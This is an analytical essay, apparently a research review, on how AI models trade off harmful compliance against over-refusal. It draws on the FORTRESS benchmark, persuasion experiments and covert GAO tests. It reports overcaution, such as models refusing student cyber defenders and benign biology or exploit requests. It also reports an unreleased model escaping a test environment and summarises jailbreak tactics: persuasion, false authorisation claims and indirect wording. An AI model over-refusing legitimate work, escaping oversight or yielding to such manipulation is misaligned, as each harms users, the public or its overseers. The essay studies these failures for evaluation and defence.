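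Eight models are on the frontier. From DeepSeek R1 to Claude 4 Opus with thinking, risk falls by about 50 points while over-refusal rises by only 1.4 points. From there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, risk falls by another 12 points and over-refusal rises by 19. The last step, from o3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the most over-refusal for each point of risk removed, with nearly 14 points more over-refusal for 3 points less risk. The leaderboard lists margins of error of 2.7 and 2.3 points for those two risk scores, so the 3-point reduction is uncertain.

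Claude Sonnet 4 is on the frontier only because its over-refusal is 0.01 points below o1's. Both figures correspond to 51 refusals among about 1,010 harmless prompts, and o1 has the lower risk. If we treat the two as tied on over-refusal, Claude Sonnet 4 drops off the frontier, leaving seven models.

The paper's own figures use only the 500 public pairs, and all 26 risk scores are 0.7 to 5.5 points higher. The correlation is about −0.73, and the frontier again has seven models, with Qwen 2.5 72B joining and o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 dropping out. The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek R1's over-refusal rate as 0.06%, but its tables give 0.60%, or three prompts in 500.

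### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4

Of the 26 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and refused the most harmless prompts, 213. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused about 45, but its risk score was nearly three times as high.

We can apply the threshold model to these results by treating the risk score as the rate of harmful compliance. This is a rough approximation because the score also counts partial help. The resulting discrimination figure also reflects how well a model resists attacks, so it is not comparable with the figures for plain requests on XSTest or OR-Bench.

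| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal | Threshold t | Discrimination d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% | 2.1 | 2.2 |

From 3.5 to 3.7, discrimination hardly changed and the threshold more than doubled. We would expect this if Anthropic had simply made the model more likely to answer any prompt, harmful or harmless, although it surely changed other things too. Over-refusal fell and risk rose within each topic: crime, political violence, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. On the public prompts about these weapons, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 50 out of 180 to 10, and the risk score rose from 11 to 40.

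Claude 4 Opus with thinking had lower risk than 3.7 Sonnet and refused fewer harmless prompts. GPT-4o refused about as few harmless prompts as Claude 4 Opus but had nearly twice the risk. Models that refuse harmless prompts at similar rates can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist attacks.

However, Claude 4 Opus's refusal rate on harmless prompts seems to be based on fewer prompts than its risk score. The risk score is an average over all 500 public adversarial prompts, but the paper's percentages for the harmless prompts correspond to whole numbers of refusals only if about 470 of the 500 received a score. Nearly all the unscored ones are about weapons. Knight and colleagues do not explain the difference. Possibly, a safety classifier blocked both kinds of prompt, and the scoring counted blocked adversarial prompts as safe but left out blocked harmless ones.

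If the roughly 30 missing prompts were refusals, over-refusal on the public set would be about 7.6% instead of the published 1.7%. That is twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.8%, and discrimination would be about 2.1, almost the same as for 3.7 Sonnet. The apparent improvement in both respects would then be another trade-off, this time towards more refusal. If a technical fault caused the gap, the published figure is probably about right.

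Claude Sonnet 4 provides better evidence of progress because its scores cover all 500 harmless prompts. Without thinking, it had a public-set risk of 27.91 and refused 21 harmless prompts, compared with 40.28 and 19 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With thinking, its risk fell to 19.57 and it refused 20. Anthropic therefore halved the risk while adding one wrong refusal in 500. The thinking run also used a different sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, so the reasoning may not account for all of the second drop in risk.

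Other developers' updates had mixed results. The March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had less than half the over-refusal of Gemini 1.5 Pro at almost the same risk. The June version did slightly worse than the March version on both measures. GPT-4.1 also did worse than GPT-4o on both, with about 29 wrong refusals instead of 17 and a risk score 6 points higher. If every update had only shifted the threshold for refusing, no model would have become worse on both measures.

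### How much weight the correlation can bear

The 26 models come from only seven developers, and models from the same developer often share training data and safety policies, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Leaving out Anthropic, whose models include the two with the most over-refusal, changes the correlation only from −0.78 to −0.77. Averaging each developer's models and correlating the seven averages strengthens it to −0.96, though three developers have only one model each.

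The pattern is less consistent within a single developer. The correlation is −0.43 among Anthropic's seven entries, which include two models tested both with and without thinking. It is −0.81 among OpenAI's eight models, but only −0.2 within each of OpenAI's two product lines, so nearly all of it comes from the gap between them. The four o-series models, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, average 22 for risk and 5.8% for over-refusal, while the four GPT models average 52 and 2.1%. The o-series also has somewhat better discrimination, at about 2.4 compared with 2.0, so the two lines differ in more than their thresholds.

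The harmless prompts may also be too easy. Fourteen of the 26 models refused between 0.5% and 3.2% of them, or roughly 5 to 32 prompts. Among these models, risk scores range from 25 to 74, and the correlation with over-refusal is only about −0.34. These refusal counts are too small to rank the models reliably, and harder prompts might have separated them better.

The red teamers were told to write harmless prompts close to the threshold of harm, but some prompts are much closer than others. A later test by some of the same researchers, which reuses many FORTRESS pairs, includes a question about whether to clean a toilet with ammonia, bleach or both. In a much closer pair, one prompt asks how someone would corrupt an organisation's training data and the other asks whether anyone has ever done so. Only close pairs like this one test whether a model can tell similar requests apart.

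Over-refusal is much higher in other tests. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These are newer models, and each figure comes from only 12 prompts asked five times, so the comparison with FORTRESS is loose. Still, a low over-refusal score on FORTRESS doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will answer a working biologist's questions. Easy harmless prompts also make a trade-off look smaller than it is, because a developer can make a model refuse much more readily before it starts to refuse those prompts.

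Another concern is that the red teamers developed the attacks on particular models. An attack refined until it worked on one model is likely to work better on that model than on others. Knight and colleagues tried to spread this effect evenly, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a group of other developers each accounting for between 19% and 21% of the prompts. They also point to five open-weight models that they did not use for writing attacks, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B. The risk scores of these five span much the same range as those of the other models. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what any of the models would have scored on attacks written without reference to a model.

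The even split between developers also doesn't correct for differences between one developer's older and newer models. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, after the red teamers had finished, so the red teamers could have refined attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not on Claude 4. Some of Claude 4's apparent improvement may come from this. It can't fully explain differences between versions, because the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out after the red teaming and had a higher risk score than the March version.

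Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found more direct evidence that the attacks depend on their wording. They combined 739 FORTRESS pairs with 496 new ones and tested 14 models in English and Korean. For five open models from American, Chinese and French developers, translating the attacks into Korean lowered the risk score by an average of 13.7 points. When the researchers asked for the same harmful help plainly, without the manipulation, translation raised compliance by 6 points. The models were not generally safer in Korean, so translation had probably weakened the attacks. A FORTRESS risk score therefore partly measures how well a model resists one set of carefully tuned English messages.

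FORTRESS also doesn't include plain versions of its harmful requests. A high risk score could therefore mean that a model has a loose threshold and would have helped anyway, or that the attack made the request look much less suspicious. Results on the plain requests in ROK-FORTRESS suggest that the attacks have a large effect. On average, the 14 models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests. On the English attacks, the closed models failed to refuse 39% and the open models 77%. The gap is large, although an answer that is not a refusal may still contain little of use to an attacker.

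In the original test, the attacks that Knight and colleagues classify as psychological and social engineering were the most effective across models, and changes to a message's style were the least effective. The published risk scores combine both types with role-play, encoded text and other tactics, so they don't measure persuasion or false-context attacks separately.

### Results for newer models

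Paired scores for newer models are scarce. The leaderboard already listed Knight and colleagues' 26 pairs in September 2025, and has since added newer models to its risk chart without their over-refusal scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking has a risk score of 20.52, close to that of Llama 3.1 405B, but we can't tell whether it refuses more or fewer harmless prompts than earlier Claude models. Other researchers also leave out over-refusal, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which ran the 500 public attacks without their harmless counterparts.

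The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives both scores. The company Writer built Palmyra x6 from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and tested it with and without the system message that Writer's service adds automatically. A single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the answers, so the scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal |
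|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6 | 2.8% |
| Palmyra x6, no system message | 44.6 | 2.6% |
| Palmyra x6, with system message | 33.0 | 3.6% |

The last two rows provide a cleaner test of the trade-off than any comparison between developers, because only the system message differs between them. Removing it would prevent 5 wrong refusals per 500 harmless prompts but raise the risk score by nearly 12 points. This fits a trade-off, but a very uneven one, at least on harmless prompts as easy as these. In the threshold model, the message slightly lowers the threshold and slightly improves discrimination, but five prompts are too few to tell which effect matters more.

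ROK-FORTRESS covers additional models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, though these are no longer the latest either. It uses a different risk score, which gives more weight to more dangerous content. Lee and colleagues found that the open-weight models tended to combine higher risk with less over-refusal. South Korea's Solar Open had low risk but refused about 19% of harmless prompts, the most of any model. Three other Korean models had above-average risk and little over-refusal. None of the 14 models had both a risk score below 15 and over-refusal below 2%.

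Averages for closed and open models show that the difference is not only a matter of thresholds.

| Models and language | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, English | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Closed, Korean | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Open, English | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Open, Korean | 26.5% | 5.9% |

In English, the closed models refused only 2.4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the open models did, but 38 points more of the attacks. Their discrimination on these figures is about 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the open models. Better training or safety classifiers in the closed models' services could explain the difference.

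Switching to Korean is more like a pure shift in threshold. The closed models refused more of both the harmful and harmless prompts in Korean, and their discrimination fell slightly, to about 1.6. Lee and colleagues also attribute part of the lower risk in Korean to general caution. But when most models did answer, their answers were also less harmful in Korean, so refusals explain only part of the lower risk.

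FORTRESS leaves out hacking, where the newest models can refuse far more often than the benchmark's low over-refusal figures suggest. *CyberDualEval* (2026) asked ten models to analyse software flaws, write code proving that a flaw is real, and write working exploits. Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every request for proof code or an exploit, including all 157 requests for proof code that the researchers rated as lower-risk. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk requests for proof code and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. The three open-weight models refused between none and ten requests each. Not all of these refusals are mistakes, because a lower-risk request can still be harmful, but the five models that refused every request for proof code or an exploit did not distinguish between lower and higher risk.

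## Persuasion experiments: how far pressure and wording change refusals

To measure the effect of pressure or wording alone, researchers have to keep the request fixed and change only how someone asks. The FORTRESS scores can't show this effect, but several 2026 experiments tested it, and models often changed their answers a great deal.

If a model can ignore pleading or flattery without disadvantaging honest users, then giving in to such pressure suggests that it is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer could improve this without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The experiments give this argument some support, but most of them applied pressure only to harmful requests or only to fairly harmless ones.

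### Seven principles of influence

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles for making people more likely to agree to a request. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning turned on. Cialdini co-wrote the paper.

Every conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers chose these from US federal lists after a pilot test, keeping to substances that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. For each principle they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the person asking was either a famous scientist or a stranger. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt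 type, 126,000 in total. A language model graded the answers as refusals, partial help or full help, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | Persuasive | Increase, in points |
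|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected figure | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | Earlier help with an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the average increase. It also isolates the effect of pressure least well, because the persuasive version puts an answer about related chemistry into the conversation before the harmful request. Some of the 36 points could come from that chemistry rather than from pressure.

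Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same throughout. Differences between supposedly neutral prompts therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than any of the principles did. In the published example, the control for commitment is just the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, so an attacker would have done better to ask plainly than to use any of those four. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because so much depends on how a prompt expresses each one.

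The 16-point average also depends on the choice of borderline substances. In the threshold model, that average corresponds to a shift of about 0.4 units in the suspicion score. For a request that models nearly always refuse, the same shift would raise compliance from 2% to only about 5%.

### Why harmless requests are needed as a control

None of the 126,000 conversations contained a harmless request. The control prompts isolate the effect of persuasion, but they can't show how many more harmless requests a model would refuse if it were made to resist persuasion.

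Suppose a model has a discrimination of 3 and a threshold of 1.5, and pressure lowers the suspicion scores of harmful requests by one unit. The developer could lower the threshold to 0.5 or train the model to ignore the pressure.

| Model | Over-refusal, plain requests | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Lower threshold | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
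| Ignores pressure | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The two remedies would look equally good in an experiment that used only harmful requests under pressure. If the experiment also included harmful requests without pressure, the lower threshold would look better. Researchers would see that the lower threshold more than quadruples over-refusal only if they also tested harmless requests.

Researchers also need to apply the pressure to harmless requests. Otherwise they could miss that a model has learned to treat pleading as a sign of harm and so refuses honest people who are upset.

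### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique is to make a request so large that the other person refuses, then make a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested it on nine models in August 2026.

Each of the 60 target questions asked for a hedged opinion that singled out one organisation for criticism, such as the most complacent advertising agency. The larger request was for a ranking of every such organisation, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan asked each target question ten times directly and ten times after the model had responded to the larger request, which it nearly always declined. A response counted as an answer only if two judge models from other developers agreed that it was one.

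| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after the larger request | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
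| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on three others. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Jordan also tried starting with a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models answered the target question more often after the related request than after the unrelated one, so retreating to a smaller version of the same request helped with every model. The models differed in how they behaved once the conversation contained a refusal.

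Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more often under each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, but it answered less often here. So a model's response to one kind of pressure doesn't reliably predict its response to another.

The target questions are mostly harmless, and Jordan notes that published specifications tell models not to withhold such opinions because of their topic. So many of the direct refusals were probably over-refusals. The study applies pressure to fairly harmless requests but never to clearly harmful ones, so we can't tell whether the technique would also get harmful help from Claude Opus 5. The Cialdini experiment has the opposite gap.

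A second test used harmless prompts from public collections that a model had answered only some of the time. The technique did not significantly increase how often any model answered, and Opus 5 answered 13.3 percentage points less often with it. Most of these prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts every time. Asking for an explanation worked far better than applying pressure, but an honest user who needed the instructions would still not get them.

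### Indirect wording

A model can also be more likely to accept a harmful request when the wording is less blunt. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three public sets. Two other models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and human annotators confirmed this for a sample.

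Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of the requests when they were indirect, 11.0% at the middle level and 1.9% when they were blunt. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the rates were 74.5%, 17.6% and 4.2%. Karne sent each version eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower.

Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the softened wording, because a softened request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests on all eight attempts when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these (86%), two separate graders both found at least one harmful answer.

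Karne also measured how strongly Gemma's internal activity signalled harm, in units of the spread among harmless requests. The threshold model uses the same unit for its suspicion score. Across the 344 requests, the signal averaged 3.8 units lower in the version Gemma answered than in the blunt version.

This test varies more than wording. The instructions for the indirect versions allowed fictional settings and harmless-sounding pretexts, so some of them contain false context. The blunt versions could state a criminal aim, which is evidence about the person asking, since honest people often ask indirectly but rarely say they want to get away with a crime. A model that ignored wording completely would lose this information, so the argument that resistance has no downside is weaker here than for pleading or praise.

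Karne reworded harmless requests in the same way, but used them to study safety classifiers rather than Gemma's refusals. The table shows the results of Karne retraining one classifier, Qwen3Guard, on different sets of requests. Each version had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of ordinary requests.

| Added training | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest questions flagged |
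|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When the training examples in all three styles were harmful, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording itself as a warning sign. Adding harmless examples in the same styles removed nearly all of the resulting false alarms on indirect requests and kept most of the improvement in detecting harmful ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although even the last version flagged many more XSTest questions than the original classifier did.

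### When low attack success comes from weak language skills

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on five open-weight models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The researchers rewrote 300 harmful questions in English using six persuasion strategies, then machine-translated the rewritten questions. The strategies come from a 2024 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, which lists forty human persuasion techniques that can raise attack success. One of the six misrepresents the purpose of the request, so the results cover some false context as well as pressure.

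Average attack success was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. Adding an instruction to answer in English raised success on Punjabi prompts about illegal activity from 68.9% to 82.2%. The prompts were otherwise the same, so in many cases the model had understood them well enough to help but wrote Punjabi too poorly to do so. The lower Punjabi average is therefore weak evidence that the models were safest in that language. The percentages suggest a sample of only about 180 prompts, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

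Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B support the same explanation. Attacks succeeded less often in Punjabi (65.1%) than in Hindi (71.6%), even though the model also refused less often in Punjabi (3.4%) than in Hindi (15.3%). It gave many more partial answers in Punjabi, which did not count as successes.

Weak language skills don't explain every low score. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, refused 55% of the Punjabi prompts but only 15% of the Hindi ones. The higher Punjabi rate could reflect better judgement or just general caution in an unfamiliar language, like the caution Lee and colleagues found in Korean. Testing harmless Punjabi requests would help to settle this, but the benchmark contains only harmful questions.

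A small effect of persuasion can also be misleading. In the Indian languages, persuasion raised attack success over plain requests by 39.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 31.6 for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 11.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mondal and colleagues explain that Llama already complied with so many plain harmful requests that persuasion could raise the rate only a little.

### Can a model ignore pressure at no cost?

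A model that ignored pressure would respond to a tearful request the same way it responds to a calm version of that request. Some honest users might lose answers they now get only by pushing, but the remedy is to stop refusing the calm version.

Jordan's results for Opus 5 show the kind of error such a model would avoid. Opus 5 answered 29% of the time with one way of asking and 66% with the other, although nothing relevant had changed. Most of the direct refusals were wrong if the questions are acceptable, and most of the later answers were wrong if they are not.

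The same study also allows a rough test of whether reducing over-refusal necessarily makes models more vulnerable to pressure. If it did, we would expect pressure to raise the answer rate most in the models that answered most often when asked directly. The rank correlation between the direct answer rate and the increase under pressure is instead about −0.38. With nine models this could easily be chance, and a model that starts low has more room to rise, but the result doesn't support a necessary trade-off.

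More direct evidence comes from training models to ignore pressure. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to give the same response to a request with irrelevant additions as they had given to the plain request. A second method trained the model's internal activity, rather than its response, to match across the two versions. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models less likely to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and the first did so without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

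The choice of method mattered more for manipulated harmful requests. Matching internal activity left refusals of harmless requests almost unchanged, but training on responses gave better protection. Irpan and colleagues therefore show that a model can gain some resistance to manipulation with almost no change in how often it refuses harmless requests, but they don't show this for strong resistance.

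Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, developed a version of consistency training in which the model learns from fresh answers throughout training. The trained model resisted about 99% of attacks on new harmful requests, even when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model. The general tests for side effects covered science, mathematics and instruction following. *Beyond the Prompt* found that a model can keep answering such tasks while refusing more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these tests are weak evidence that the resistance came without more of those refusals.

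In an example from Han and colleagues, the trained model refuses to write a film scene about a scam, just as it would refuse to write a script for a real scam. This stops people who use fiction as cover, but it could also turn away screenwriters. Their stated purpose can be a good reason to help, unlike praise or a deadline.

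## Stated context: genuine cyber defenders and undercover federal testers

A user may have a good reason to ask about something harmful, but a model usually can't verify it. Two 2026 studies found errors in opposite directions. Student cyber defenders who truthfully mentioned their role were refused more often than those who didn't, while federal investigators who hid their purpose obtained attack plans from all four chatbots they tested.

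### Students at a cyber defence competition

At the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-message conversations from the competition. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which also published FORTRESS. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. All three models date from 2024.

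The models most often refused tasks that matter a great deal during an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points), 34.3% about analysing malware and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Yet these words and mentions of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole request did much better, so the models were responding to more than individual words.

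The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The method may therefore overcount refusals on the tasks that seem worst affected.

Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand. The search had flagged 100 of these as refusals, while the human majority counted 70. The two methods agreed on 160 responses, so the search wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 real refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. However, half of this sample was flagged, compared with only 12% of the full data. If the search mislabelled the same shares of flagged and unflagged responses there, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the false alarms. The overall rate of 12% may therefore be about right,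 even if many individual labels are wrong.

The most surprising result concerns authorisation.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Mention of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Same tasks, rewritten to remove the mention | 13.7% |
| Attack-related words, no mention of authorisation | 28.7% |
| Attack-related words and a mention of authorisation | 50.0% |

These percentages imply that only about 100 to 150 requests mentioned authorisation and that about ten of those also contained attack-related words, so the 50% in the last row is probably five refusals out of ten. The search for authorisation was also loose, because it counted phrases such as "our network" and the word "defender", which would match a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program.

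The rewriting test comes closer to showing cause and effect because the task stayed the same. But the researchers rewrote requests that models had already refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so models might have answered some of those requests if the researchers had resent them unchanged, and they don't report checking this. There is good evidence that mentioning authorisation didn't help these students much, but weaker evidence that it hurt them.

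A model that becomes more suspicious when someone claims authorisation may be reasoning soundly. Suppose 1,000 people send much the same request, 40 of them malicious. If 5% of the honest senders (48 people) and 30% of the malicious ones (12 people) claim authorisation, then one in five people who claim it is malicious, compared with one in 25 of all senders. These numbers are invented, but Campbell and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers.

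Other studies found that claims of authorisation work very well. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system after being told that the work was authorised. Whenever a model refused, repeating the claim once was enough to overcome the refusal. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that making a harmful task look authorised was very effective at getting models to do it. The models in that study paid little attention to the systems they were working on and based their refusals almost entirely on the wording of the request, which is the evidence a liar can most easily fake.

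Newer models also still refuse some genuine defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. The case involved professionals in a real emergency, but it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

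### The covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each in spring 2026. It released the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the tests used a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two used one about an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random.

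*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They started with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adapting each message to the previous answer. They planned to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

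Every platform produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing content or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with what it calls common techniques. GAO judged each of the four sets of information viable, meaning a person could probably carry out a plan based on it.

GAO checked the information by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander, and by visiting suggested locations. It built no device and, as Brinsa notes, acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. It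 adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

It is hard to tell how much the false context contributed. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic accepts that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, which suggests that deception played a part. But GAO didn't publish its techniques, and pretending to be an ordinary person wouldn't make a request for attack plans legitimate. The testers may have owed much of their success to persistence, persuasion or indirect wording.

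The tests also provide little information about the platforms' exact failure rates. If each test had only a 50% chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed one time in 16. GAO did not disclose which platform gave which result, and all four companies say they have since improved their products.

The result of GAO's ChatGPT test depends on whether one counts individual responses or the test as a whole. Brinsa reports that, by OpenAI's count, only three of the 325 responses (about 0.9%) fell short of the company's current policy, yet GAO counted the whole test as a success for the attacker. Repeated attempts probably explain some of the difference, but the investigators also learned from each answer, and several acceptable answers can add up to a harmful plan.

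GAO's Kevin Walsh gave a similar account of discussing more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The company classified about a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

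### What models know about context

Models might handle context badly because they don't understand how it changes what is safe. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by describing the situation in which each request was made. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of 450 requests appears once in a safe context and once in an unsafe one, and about 21 people judged each combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority on 89.5% of the 900 items, and Llama 3 70B agreed on 86.1%.

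A model that ignored context would agree with people only about half the time, if people usually judged the safe contexts safe and the unsafe ones unsafe. Even these 2024 models clearly took context into account. But the test presents the context as part of the situation to be judged, so a model doesn't have to decide whether a user is lying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the model that most often refused the student defenders. It could recognise that context makes a request acceptable and still give little weight to an actual user's claim.

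Models can also help with requests that they label as misconduct when asked directly. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models on legitimate and dishonest requests for help with research. When asked directly, the models identified 91% of the best-disguised dishonest requests as misconduct, but they refused only about a third of them when asked to do the work. They also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, but refused only 2% of those.

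Telling the models to assess each request before answering made their behaviour match their judgement more closely. Refusals of dishonest requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate ones rose from 2% to 6%. In the threshold model, the instruction lowered the refusal threshold and improved discrimination (d) from about 2.3 to 2.7. So at least part of the problem is that models don't always act on what they can already recognise, and developers can improve this without any new information about the user.

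### Whether models trust context too little or too much

The student defenders gained little or nothing from telling the truth, while in other tests, claims of authorisation made models comply almost every time. We don't know how often the same model both disregards true claims and accepts false ones on the same kind of request.

The competition study and the GAO tests can't answer this, and it would be wrong to combine their results into one error rate. The competition study counts refusals of single messages by models from 2024, while GAO counts whole tests in 2026, in which investigators could keep trying for hours. The students asked about computer security, where the same technique can protect a system or break into it, while GAO's investigators wanted plans for physical attacks. Refusing 12% of legitimate questions about explosives would be much easier to justify than refusing 12% of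 legitimate security questions, because the refusals might prevent much greater harm.

The two studies also label requests differently. Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake because everyone at the competition had a legitimate purpose. One student asked for a tool to try default passwords across a network, which an attacker could request in the same words. XSTest's question about killing a Python process, by contrast, is harmless whoever asks it.

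### Testing the same context on harmless and harmful requests

A better experiment would send matched harmless and harmful requests to the same model, each with and without the same stated context. Suppose a model has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, and the context changes some suspicion scores by half a unit.

| Effect of the stated context | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
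| None | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Lowers suspicion of both kinds of request | 2.3% | 50.0% |
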